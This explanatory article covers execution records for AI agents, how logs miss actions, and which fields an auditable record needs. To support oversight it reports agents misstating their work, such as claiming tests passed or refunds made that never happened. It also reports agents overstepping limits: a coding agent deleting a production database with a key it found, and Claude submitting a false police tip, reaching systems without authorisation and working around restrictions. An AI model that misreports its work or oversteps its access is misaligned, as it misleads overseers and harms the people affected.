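# Per-call execution records for AI agents: what they contain, when they are written, and how missing ones are detected

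## What is a per-call execution record, and how does it differ from an agent's account of its session?

A per-call execution record is stored evidence of a single action by an AI agent. It shows which operation the agent requested, with what inputs and on whose authority, and what came back. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and other software carries them out. For example, coding agents edit files and run tests, and customer-service agents look up orders and change bookings. Nobody watches each step, so people often have to work out afterwards what the agent did. The easiest thing to read is usually the agent's own summary of its work, but that summary is not an execution record, and agents get their summaries wrong often enough for the difference to matter.

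### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that a 450-dollar coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's developers have given the model descriptions of a few tools, which are operations it may request. One looks up orders, one sends email, and one, `issue_refund`, returns money to a customer's card.

The model processes the complaint and produces a short structured request, called a tool call, with or without ordinary prose. In the format the AI company Anthropic uses for its Claude models, described in *Handle tool calls*, the request contains a unique id, the name of the tool and the input, which here would be the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because "the model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model doesn't receive the code behind `issue_refund`,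 only a description of the inputs and, later, the result.

The harness is the software that runs the tool calls. It sends the customer's message and the tool descriptions to the model, picks the tool call out of the reply, passes it on and returns the result. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, use "harness" for a wider layer that also includes permissions, memory and policy checks, on the grounds that a model can act only through what its operator has built around it. Some operators also put a gateway between the harness and the tools. Tool calls pass through this separate component, which can log or refuse them whatever the harness does. In the shop, the gateway forwards the request to the payment service, which refunds 450 dollars to the card and returns a confirmation number.

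The harness then adds that answer to the conversation under the original request's id so the model can match the two. If the payment service had failed, the harness could have set an error flag and passed on the error message. The model then either makes another tool call, which repeats the loop, or writes a closing message, which here is "I refunded the customer."

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, is similar in that each tool has a unique name, takes arguments and returns a result or an error. Its guidance recommends, but does not require, that client software log tool usage for auditing. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search, and the operator's harness receives an account of the finished call without having carried it out.

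### Three accounts of the same refund

The closing message is a session narrative, a prose account of the whole session, usually written by the agent itself. The shop's manager learns from its four words how the complaint ended, and might learn from a longer narrative why the agent chose a refund over a replacement.

Engineers keep a debugging trace for a different purpose, to find out why a system is slow or broken. A trace follows one request from service to service as a series of timed steps, or spans. OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes conventions for such monitoring data, has begun to cover AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, define a span for a call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool call. For the refund, a trace might show that the model answered in two seconds and the payment service in six.

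A trace can hold every detail an auditor would want, but it isn't guaranteed to be kept. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* advises that "you do not need 100% of your traces" when most requests succeed at an acceptable speed. This is sensible engineering, but it means a sampling rule can discard the trace of a successful refund, so a missing trace is not evidence that no refund was made.

An execution record documents one call in two entries. The intent entry is stored before the call runs, so that it exists even if the system crashes halfway, and it lists who is calling which tool, with what arguments and on what authority. The outcome entry is stored once the call returns or fails, and it contains the response, the status and the end time. Both entries include a call id, which should also appear in every other log that mentions the call. The component that produces the record, called its writer,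 could be the harness, the gateway or something else. The choice of writer matters because a writer can omit or falsify an entry.

| Question about the refund | Session narrative | Debugging trace | Execution record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent choose a refund? | Often, in the agent's own words | Rarely | No |
| Why did the refund take eight seconds? | No | Yes, if kept | Only start and end times |
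| Did the agent request it, and for how much? | Only on the agent's word | Yes, if kept and if it includes arguments | Yes, from the intent entry |
| Who authorised it? | Only on the agent's word | Usually not | Yes, from the intent entry |
| What did the payment service answer? | In paraphrase, if at all | Status and timing, sometimes more | Yes, from the outcome entry |
| Did the agent issue any other refunds? | No | No | Not from one record |

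An audit trail is broader than a per-call execution record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and governance decisions across a model's life, from training data to deployment. Such a trail would show the shop which version of the model was live on the day of the complaint and who approved its release, but the shop needs the record of the call to account for the 450 dollars.

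### Why a narrative can drift from the calls

The harness can log a tool call as it executes the call. By contrast, the model generates the closing message from whatever the conversation contains by then, and nothing in the basic loop checks the message against the calls. The model can write "I refunded the customer" after a successful refund, a failed one, or no `issue_refund` call at all.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, give real examples from coding sessions. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, the shared copy of the code, but the log showed that it had inspected the changes and checked their status without running a push command. Another said that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. A third announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) but had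 run no command to create one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that none of this requires an intention to deceive, since each agent may well have "believed" it had reached the state it described.

An agent's plan may partly explain why its report differs from the log. Agents often announce their steps before taking them, and the announcement stays in the conversation that the model later summarises. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of steps in the plan, the log and the report for 2,327 sessions. When an agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent had strayed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan (a rank correlation of about 0.55). So if the shop's agent had promised a refund and then done something else, it could report the refund as done. The data don't establish why this happens, and the comparison covers only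 the types of step and their order.

Omission is more common. Across 5,115 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report referred on average to 9.4% of the actions behind it. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report four claims. The percentage can understate what a report covers, because the matching rule credited each claim with at most one action. A sentence such as "I updated the configuration files" would count once even if it covered six edits. Much of the gap is therefore due to brevity, but a brief report may still not help someone looking for a particular call, since "I resolved the complaint" might cover one refund or two. Shi and DiFranzo make the related point that a concise summary can hide when the decisive action occurred.

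### How often the reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of false claims, as opposed to missing ones, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each session that contained one. After removing material that was not a work report or that they could not classify, they had 435 reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second author verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if it conflicted with the evidence or went identifiably beyond it, and the absence of a test was not enough by itself.

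Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Most of those contained more than one, with 43 reports containing two and 57 containing three or more.

In a separate part of the study, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user challenged them. Of these, 235 overstated success, and only 13 misstated the action history, meaning whether or when an action took place or what it changed. The figure of more than a third is therefore not the rate at which agents invent their actions. In one case of overstated success, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had taken every one of those steps, but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the user's pull request tracked. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that refunds the wrong order and reports the complaint as settled.

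A list of calls without their arguments would have supported the statement "Done". A record that included the arguments would have shown where the push went, but somebody would still have had to compare that destination with the request. No record of calls can show whether a bug is fixed if nobody ran the program.

Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a description of their sample, not as a rate for all agents. The sessions come from public repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work. These developers are early adopters, and their sessions are probably not typical of company software. Yang and colleagues left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence but kept those reports in the total, which, if anything, lowers the share. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection of sessions, so the two studies are not independent. They also tried to count false claims with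 a language model, but its verdicts agreed poorly with hand coding (a kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they rightly drew no conclusion from the count.

Agents claim to have made calls that never ran far more often when the task is long and dull. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and searched the tool results for text from each file. They counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152.

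Those rates are bad, but Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates do not carry over to a three-step refund. The researchers suggest that training may cause the behaviour by rewarding the appearance of finished work. A grader may score a convincing summary above an honest admission of a gap, and claiming to have read a file takes much less work than reading it. They did not test this explanation.

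The closest evidence to the shop example comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. A program had already checked the final state of the database after each conversation and found it wrong in 1,730 cases. In 616 of these, or 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations, the agent's last message announced success. In one example, an airline agent told the customer that it had processed a refund of 686 dollars, but the database had no trace of it. Advani sorted the closing messages by their wording, so the 616 may include conversations in which the agent issued the refund it mentioned but failed at another part of the task. Hand checks of 200 messages agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

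False success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail conversations but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani declines to call this cause and effect, since there was only one such setting and it produced just 15 cases. Still, the difference is what one would expect if a second party's view of events keeps an agent's account accurate.

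### Unaltered is not the same as complete

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat accountability as the goal, which is reached when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of using that evidence to reconstruct the system's behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility.

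Evidence can fall short in two ways that people easily confuse. Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries since the writer stored them. Completeness means that every action in scope has a record. Suppose the shop's agent issued forty refunds last month:

- Integrity fails alone if all forty have records but someone has since changed one amount from 450 dollars to 45.
- Completeness fails alone if nobody has touched a single entry but the log contains only thirty-nine of the refunds.

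Neither property makes an entry true, because a writer can store a false entry that then stays unaltered. Completeness also doesn't determine how much each entry holds, so Nian and colleagues measure action coverage and record fidelity separately. Action coverage is the share of an agent's relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each action that does appear. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries and the returned data has high coverage but low fidelity.

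Most technology for protecting logs addresses integrity, not completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal and guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder." Checks of stored entries don't cover an event that was never durably written because, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out, such an event leaves a verifier nothing to examine.

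*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented teaching example in which a firm's agent emails documents to people outside the company and keeps a log of what it sends. The log is signed and hash-chained, meaning that each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so anyone with an independent copy of a fingerprint can compare it with the log to detect later edits. An auditor verifies the log and finds nothing wrong. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own log, shows four from the same account. The auditor cannot tell from the verified log whether the agent sent the fourth by a route the log did not cover, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the agent's account.

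## How do an agent's actions come to leave no record?

An action leaves a record only if a program on its path writes an entry and that entry reaches storage and stays there. The auditor with the unexplained fourth email could not tell whether one of these steps had failed. Such failures are often unintentional. For example, a developer may never have added logging to one route, or a program may have discarded entries to keep running.

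### Paths without logging

An agent's action is logged only if it takes a route where a developer has put logging code. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that a log entry appears "at the discretion of the code path that produces it" and carries no guarantee of completeness. Suppose the shop logs tool calls at its gateway, but its agent can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. If the agent finds a key to the payment service, it can send a refund request directly, and the gateway won't log the request because it never handles it.

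A coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, took a route of this kind on 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

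Railway already had two safer routes, a dashboard that gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion and a server for AI tools that offered only a fixed set of operations. The agent used neither. It sent its request to Railway's programming interface, which accepted it just as it would have accepted one from a person's command line or an automated script, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A log kept at the server for AI tools would therefore have had no entry for the deletion.

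The text of the request survived, and both Crane and Abdelwahab published it, though neither says which log it came from. PocketOS did not need a log to notice the loss, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. Crane had asked for this explanation after the deletion and, like any session narrative, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The most useful records were external. Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through its programming interface.

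A vendor may also add logging to a route only after people have started using it. Microsoft (2025) announced that its audit log would begin to include administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as deploying or updating one, between late October and mid-November 2025. An investigator who finds no entry from before the rollout therefore cannot conclude that nobody changed an agent. Although these are people's actions, adding logging late for agents' actions leaves the same gap.

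### One entry for many actions

A log can cover a route and still undercount the actions on it. Some agents, for example, have a batch tool, which runs a script of many operations as a single tool call. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), a log "itemises" a route if it holds one record for each action taken through it. The same log may itemise direct tool calls but not scripts.

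If the shop's agent writes a script that refunds every customer on a list, the harness may log only one call. Keeping the call's arguments helps, because the log then contains the text of the script. But the script may only say to process a file, in which case the number of refunds depends on what the file held that day. The log also has only one outcome entry for the whole script, so if the script stops with an error after 23 of 40 refunds, the log shows one failed call even though 23 customers were refunded.

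Even without a script, one request can have several effects. The request at PocketOS contained one volume's identifier and did not mention backups, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that all the volume's backups were lost with it. Abdelwahab explains that the request set off a cascading deletion, which made the backups look unavailable, while Railway kept separate disaster copies elsewhere. A reader would have to know how Railway's system worked to learn from the request what the agent had put at risk.

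### Entries lost on the way to storage

Writing an entry and storing it are often separate steps, because waiting for storage slows a call down. Many programs keep new entries in a memory buffer and send them in batches to a collector, a server that stores logs. If the collector stops responding, the buffer fills, and the program must slow down, use more and more memory, or discard entries.

Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that decides whether requests comply with an operator's rules, can discard records of an agent's actions. A gateway can use it to check whether each tool call is allowed, and the program can log every check and its result. It uploads these log entries periodically, according to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*. If an upload fails, it puts the batch back in the queue and waits longer before the next attempt, so a short outage delays entries without losing them.

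In a long outage the buffer fills and the program drops old events, according to the Open Policy Agent configuration reference. If the buffer had room for 1,000 entries and the outage produced 1,500, the first 500 would be lost. Those entries cover the start of the trouble, which an investigator would probably most want to see.

Entries can also disappear while the collector is working normally. Operators can limit how many decisions the program buffers per second, and it drops any above the limit. An agent stuck in a loop, issuing refund after refund, could exceed that limit. Operators can also write rules that drop whole classes of entry, for instance everything except deletions. If a rule only erases a sensitive field, such as a password, readers can tell because the entry lists what the rule erased, but a dropped entry can't contain such a list.

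Code that retries failed uploads can itself lose records. GitHub's *Fix discarded logs on chunk upload failure* describes a past bug in Open Policy Agent that affected uploads split into pieces because of their size. If one piece failed to upload, the program saved that piece for the next attempt but discarded the entries waiting behind it.

This loss is avoidable. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes an enterprise version of the program that lets operators keep the buffer on disk. When the memory buffer is full, this version slows down the software that produces the entries.

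PayPal ran into the same problem with a gateway that carries requests from more than 12,000 developers, and from hundreds of business applications, to AI models. The gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source proxy. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, report that the first version put usage records in an in-memory queue and sent them on later. It lost records silently in four situations:

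- The queue was full.
- The gateway had used up its retries.
- A running copy of the service shut down.
- The client disconnected before the last part of the response, which contained the usage figures.

If a user disconnected partway through an answer, for example by closing the window, the old design could lose the record of the call even though they had used the model.

PayPal's engineers moved the record to Envoy's own access log. Envoy writes a line for every request, including rejected and interrupted ones, even when the service that makes the access decisions is down. The lines go to the machine's disk, and a separate program sends them to a data warehouse. A hard crash of the proxy or the failure of a whole machine can still lose a few seconds of entries. Sasidharan and colleagues don't say how many records the old queue lost, but they ran the old and new systems side by side during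 the change to compare them.

The new log could also lose the part of an entry that identifies the caller, because Envoy silently discards that data unless a setting allows it through. The engineers discovered this only when they tested the whole system with a real copy of Envoy. The log is also limited to what passes through the gateway, which handles calls to models. It can show which tools a model requested, but the tools run elsewhere, and PayPal controls access to them through a separate platform.

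PayPal chose to let traffic continue when monitoring fails, although its gateway refuses requests when the access check fails. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for a "black-box recorder" for agents, similarly describes its capture software as "fail-open, bounded, isolated". Fail-open means that the agent keeps working even if the recorder cannot record what it does. Whether a refund should go ahead unrecorded depends on the consequences of blocking it.

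A crash can destroy an entry that the database has already confirmed. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a faster setting, asynchronous commit, that confirms a write before the data reaches the disk. *No Decision Without a Record* tested this setting in a service that approves tool calls and records each decision. After crashes in five test runs, the database was missing seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run. In the shop, the agent could have received permission and issued the 450-dollar refund before the record of that permission vanished. The test ran on one laptop, so it shows that such losses can happen but not how often. PostgreSQL's documentation warns against the setting when a client will rely on a confirmed write to act in the outside world, as an agent's client often does.

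Finally, a person or an agent with enough access can deliberately remove or alter entries. Anthropic's case studies of misaligned behaviour include one in which an agent altered records.

### The file that Copilot's log left out

Microsoft 365 Copilot can find and summarise a company's documents for an employee. Microsoft's audit log normally shows which files Copilot opened. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing it. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he found the flaw by accident while trying to trigger log entries to test a product his company was developing.

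Accounts differ on what the log contained. Korman calls the log empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event without the name of the file. These descriptions are consistent if Microsoft's service recorded the conversation with Copilot but left out the file.

Whether this is a missing record depends on what counts as an action. If the action is the conversation, the log recorded it but left out a field, which is the record fidelity problem that Nian and colleagues describe. If the action is opening the file, the log has no record of it. A company investigating a leak would care about the file, but it would search the log for the file's name and find nothing. An entry that omits the file would also look much like an entry for a conversation that never used one.

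Korman reported the problem, and Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros then tried a similar request and found the files listed in the audit record. This was a single check by one user, but it was independent of Microsoft, which ran both Copilot and the log.

According to heise online, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had already shown the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Customers' logs may therefore have been incomplete for a year or more before the fix. Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to notify customers.

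### Records that nobody read

Better logging would have helped in the Copilot case, but it would have made little difference when an AI model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, because two separate systems had stored evidence of the tip.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a police website, was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled someone matching the description in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions."

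Anthropic's test logs and the police website's records both contained the false tip that Claude had submitted. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had submitted it. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then searched the tip records and found the submission, which the system had marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept investigators from seeing the false lead, but also from learning that an AI model was sending false leads. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

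Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. It groups the cases Anthropic had found into four categories: Claude had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on a server through a software flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

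An earlier set of incidents illustrates how hard it is to read everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests, which found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

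The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January, so evidence of it had existed for about seven months. Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to conceal its actions in any of the four cases.

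Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the first stage having flagged the right transcripts and on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

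An auditor may also know which case to examine and still be unable to find its records. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes this problem at a financial institution that used agents in identity checks on customers. The logs of tool calls were good enough for debugging but lacked the case number under which the institution filed its decision, so an auditor could not reliably trace a decision against an applicant back to the documents and policy checks behind it. After the institution required every tool call to carry the case number, its internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case.

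## What must each record contain?

At the financial institution, the logs were good enough for debugging, but auditors couldn't trace decisions through them because one case number was missing. Every field in a record is there because somebody will eventually ask a question that depends on it, so the easiest way to choose the fields is to start from those questions.

### A record of the refund

Below is one way to record the 450-dollar refund, with invented values. The gateway stored the first entry before it forwarded the request to the payment service and the second after it received the response. The shop requires a staff member to approve every refund first.

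```json
[
  {
    "entry": "intent",
    "call_id": "call-7f31",
    "session_id": "sess-0412",
    "writer": "gateway-1",
    "agent": {
      "id": "complaints-agent",
      "version": "3.2.0",
      "model": "example-model-2026-09"
    },
    "on_behalf_of": "team:customer-support",
    "requested_by": "customer:88120",
    "tool": { "name": "issue_refund", "version": "1.4" },
    "arguments": {
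      "order_id": "A-10925",
      "amount": "450.00",
      "currency": "USD"
    },
    "policy": {
      "id": "refund-rules",
      "version": "7",
      "decision": "allow"
    },
    "authority": {
      "grant": "g-2207",
      "approved_by": "staff:014",
      "approved_at": "2026-11-12T14:01:40Z"
    },
    "start_time": "2026-11-12T14:03:09Z"
  },
  {
    "entry": "outcome",
    "call_id": "call-7f31",
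    "session_id": "sess-0412",
    "writer": "gateway-1",
    "end_time": "2026-11-12T14:03:15Z",
    "status": "success",
    "response": {
      "confirmation": "R-55310",
      "amount_refunded": "450.00",
      "currency": "USD"
    }
  }
]
```

An operator who signs or chains entries would add fields for that to both of them.

### What each field is for

Each record must contain a **call id** and a **session id**. Suppose a log shows two refund requests for 450 dollars, one second apart. If they share a call id, the harness probably repeated one request after a network error. Without ids, a reader can't tell whether that happened or the agent refunded the customer twice. In Zhao's teaching example, the log entry for one email has no id and names no permission. A storage migration also destroyed the permission server's log for that hour, so nobody can determine whether the email was approved.

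The session id links a call to the others in the same session. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the content, gets a person's approval and sends the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them, so refused calls need records too. *Decision Records* (B, 2026) defines a record that covers both "allow" and "deny" decisions, and the toolkit in Microsoft's *Audit and compliance* has separate event types for calls that ran and calls that policy blocked.

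**Agent and model version.** Each record must contain both versions, because a developer can switch the model without changing the agent's code. If the agent starts refunding the wrong orders, the versions help the shop find what changed and which other refunds to check.

**The person or agent on whose behalf the call runs.** The sample has two fields for this because the customer asked for the refund but the agent acted for the support team. Longer chains are harder to trace. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch data from an outside service. The log shows only the second agent's request, so an auditor would see who made the call but not who started the task, and might blame the wrong party. An architecture draft at the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards) similarly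 describes existing audit systems as often capturing isolated events without consistently showing delegation or what the user wanted.

Each record must contain the **tool name and version**, because a call's arguments can't be interpreted reliably without the tool's definition. For example, if version 1.4 of `issue_refund` takes an amount in dollars and version 1.5 takes it in cents, an argument of 450 means $450 in version 1.4 but $4.50 in version 1.5.

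Each record must contain the call's arguments. Without them, a record of a call to `issue_refund` doesn't show which refund was issued. Zhao singles out the "effect-setting" arguments, which determine what the call does to the world. For an email these include the recipient, and for a refund they are the order, the amount and the currency.

**Policy decision and authority.** The record needs separate fields for these because a program's verdict that a call fits the rules is different from a person's permission to make it. The policy field must include the policy's version, or a later reader will check the call against whatever rules apply by then. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, also has the operator store a hash of the policy files, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the files change at all. Farley sensibly requires that outsiders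 be able to recompute the hash from published files, because otherwise they can't verify which files it refers to.

Zhao uses a teaching example based on OAuth to show why the authority field should point to something outside the agent. In OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, an authorization server issues each permission as a grant. The log entry for one email refers to a grant, and the server's own log shows that a user approved it for that recipient and attachment. The entry for a second email contains only a confirmation from the agent's chat window. Both entries look like evidence of approval, but the server has no grant matching the second, so that email broke the firm's policy.

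**Start and end time.** An approval counts only if it came before the action. For the properly approved email, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. If the logs had recorded only the date, an auditor could not have ruled out an approval given after delivery. End times also show which calls overlapped, such as two refunds that ran at once and each passed a check against the same daily limit.

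The **response** shows what information the agent had received from the call when it took its next step. If the payment service refunded only 400 dollars but the agent told the customer 450, the shop can find the discrepancy by comparing the response with the agent's message. It can also use the confirmation number in the response to look up the transaction in the payment service's own records.

**Status.** Each record should state the call's status so that reviewers don't have to infer it from the other fields. Farley warns that an "allow" decision shows only that the action was permitted. Farley describes reviewers who wrongly conclude that an action happened because policy allowed it, or that policy blocked it because they find no sign that it ran. A status of "timeout" means only that the harness stopped waiting, and the payment service may have completed the refund a moment later.

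### Measuring what a log is missing

The two measures that Nian and colleagues propose, action coverage and record fidelity, are easy to compute for the shop's forty refunds. The log contains entries for 39 of them, so

action coverage = 39 / 40 = 97.5%.

The shop can compute this only because it knows from another source that there were forty.

Record fidelity is the share of required fields that each record contains, averaged over the 39 recorded refunds. The required fields are the nine headings above.

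In log A, 26 records are complete. The other 13 come from an older version of the harness and lack three fields each: the authority, the tool version and the end time. Each of those 13 has six fields out of nine, so

record fidelity = (26 × 1 + 13 × 6/9) / 39 = 88.9%.

In log B, every record has eight fields, and the missing one is always the authority:

record fidelity = (39 × 8/9) / 39 = 88.9%.

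The scores are identical, but Log A is more useful for checking whether staff approved the refunds, as the shop's rule requires. The manager can check 26 of them with Log A and none with Log B.

Nian and colleagues consider structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A log can show that the system complied with such a policy, show that it violated the policy, or contain too little information to decide. They state as a general proposition that a policy is undecidable from a log if at least one step could help to decide it, but the records of all such steps lack the same required field.

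Log B shows why. Its entries would be the same whether staff approved all 39 refunds or none, so no analysis of them can determine which happened. Logging ten times as many calls in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues say themselves that this is not a deep result, but it matters to anyone designing a log format, because omitting one field disables every rule that depends on it for as long as the format is in use.

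Because the condition is "every step in *S*," the refund entry doesn't have to contain the approval if the approval has its own entry that an auditor can link to the refund. Another record, such as an email from the manager, could still settle a question that is "undecidable from that log."

Zhao extends the test from single actions to claims about many actions. Suppose the shop claims that staff approved every refund last month. If the approval log is complete for that period, one authenticated refund without approval contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the shop must show that the log includes every refund and that each one complied. Log A could therefore refute the claim but not establish it. Even if all 26 complete records show an approval, 13 refunds remain unresolved and one has no record.

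An average is therefore a poor target for a designer. Nian and colleagues define a system as auditable only if it meets a separate threshold on each of several measures, including the share of policies that can be decided from the log. If the shop has five rules and two depend on the approver, at most three of the five, or 60%, can be decided from log B, even though its fidelity is nearly 89%.

Some rules cannot be checked from the record alone, even when every field is present. Zhao gives the example of a rule that an agent "discloses no identifying information". A full record contains the text the agent sent, but deciding whether that text identifies anyone takes judgement.

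### What the draft standards ask for

These records have no agreed format. Several people have proposed formats in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it, and it creates no legal duty, even where it uses the word "MUST".

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general log format for agents. Its August revision has twelve mandatory fields, plus others that depend on the type of action. Farley's narrower draft defines signed receipts for access decisions, meant for outsiders who did not observe the decision and do not trust whoever made it.

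| Question about the refund | Sharif | Farley, decision receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Which call and session? | Both ids required | Session id optional |
| Which agent, version and model? | Agent and version required, model optional | No field, apart from an optional trust tier |
| On whose behalf? | No field | No field |
| Which tool and version? | Name required, version optional | Name required |
| With what arguments? | Hash required, raw values banned | Hash optional, raw values banned |
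| What did policy decide? | A denial shows as the outcome, policy reference optional | Decision required, policy hash optional |
| When? | One time per record | Time of the receipt |
| What came back? | Hash required | Hash optional |
| Did it succeed? | Required | No, needs a second receipt |

Neither format has a field for the person who prompted the call. An operator can add one, and Sharif's draft calls for software to preserve unfamiliar fields in the part of the record that describes the action. But a company could follow the draft fully and still produce logs that don't show whose request led to a refund.

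Sharif's outcome field is also easy to misread. "Success" means that the action completed as intended if the record was written after the call, but only that the agent had permission to proceed if it was written before. Another mandatory field shows which kind of record it is, but anyone who searches the log for successful refunds without filtering on that field will count refunds that never happened. The sample record above avoids this by using "allow" for the decision and "success" for the result.

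Many of the gaps in Farley's receipts follow from their purpose, which is to let a company prove to a customer that it checked a call against policy without revealing the call's details. But the shop could not use these receipts for its own audit. Even the optional cross-reference for matching receipts from different systems leaves out the amount, because it is a hash of only the agent, the type of action, the required permissions and the time.

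A third draft, AIMS, has more institutional backing, as an IETF working group had adopted it by September 2026. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the draft's authors, says that AIMS began as a personal draft and that it combines existing identity standards because the industry has "an assembly gap", not a shortage of standards. AIMS sets seven minimum fields for audit records. According to Zhao, these include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. The security organisation OWASP asks operators to log those arguments in its 2026 list of top risks for agents.

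This is a serious omission, because a log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent requested a refund and that the server allowed it, without recording the amount or the order. By the proposition above, no rule with a spending limit would be decidable from such a log. AIMS does not forbid the extra fields. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a companion record that meets the AIMS minimum and also commits cryptographically to the exact bytes of the request. Anyone who still has the request could then check it against the record.

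As of late 2025, OpenTelemetry's conventions for tool calls have named fields for the arguments and the result. Both are off unless the operator turns them on, because they may contain sensitive data. Microsoft's toolkit instead provides a field for arbitrary data, strips secrets from it, and lets the developer decide what else to include.

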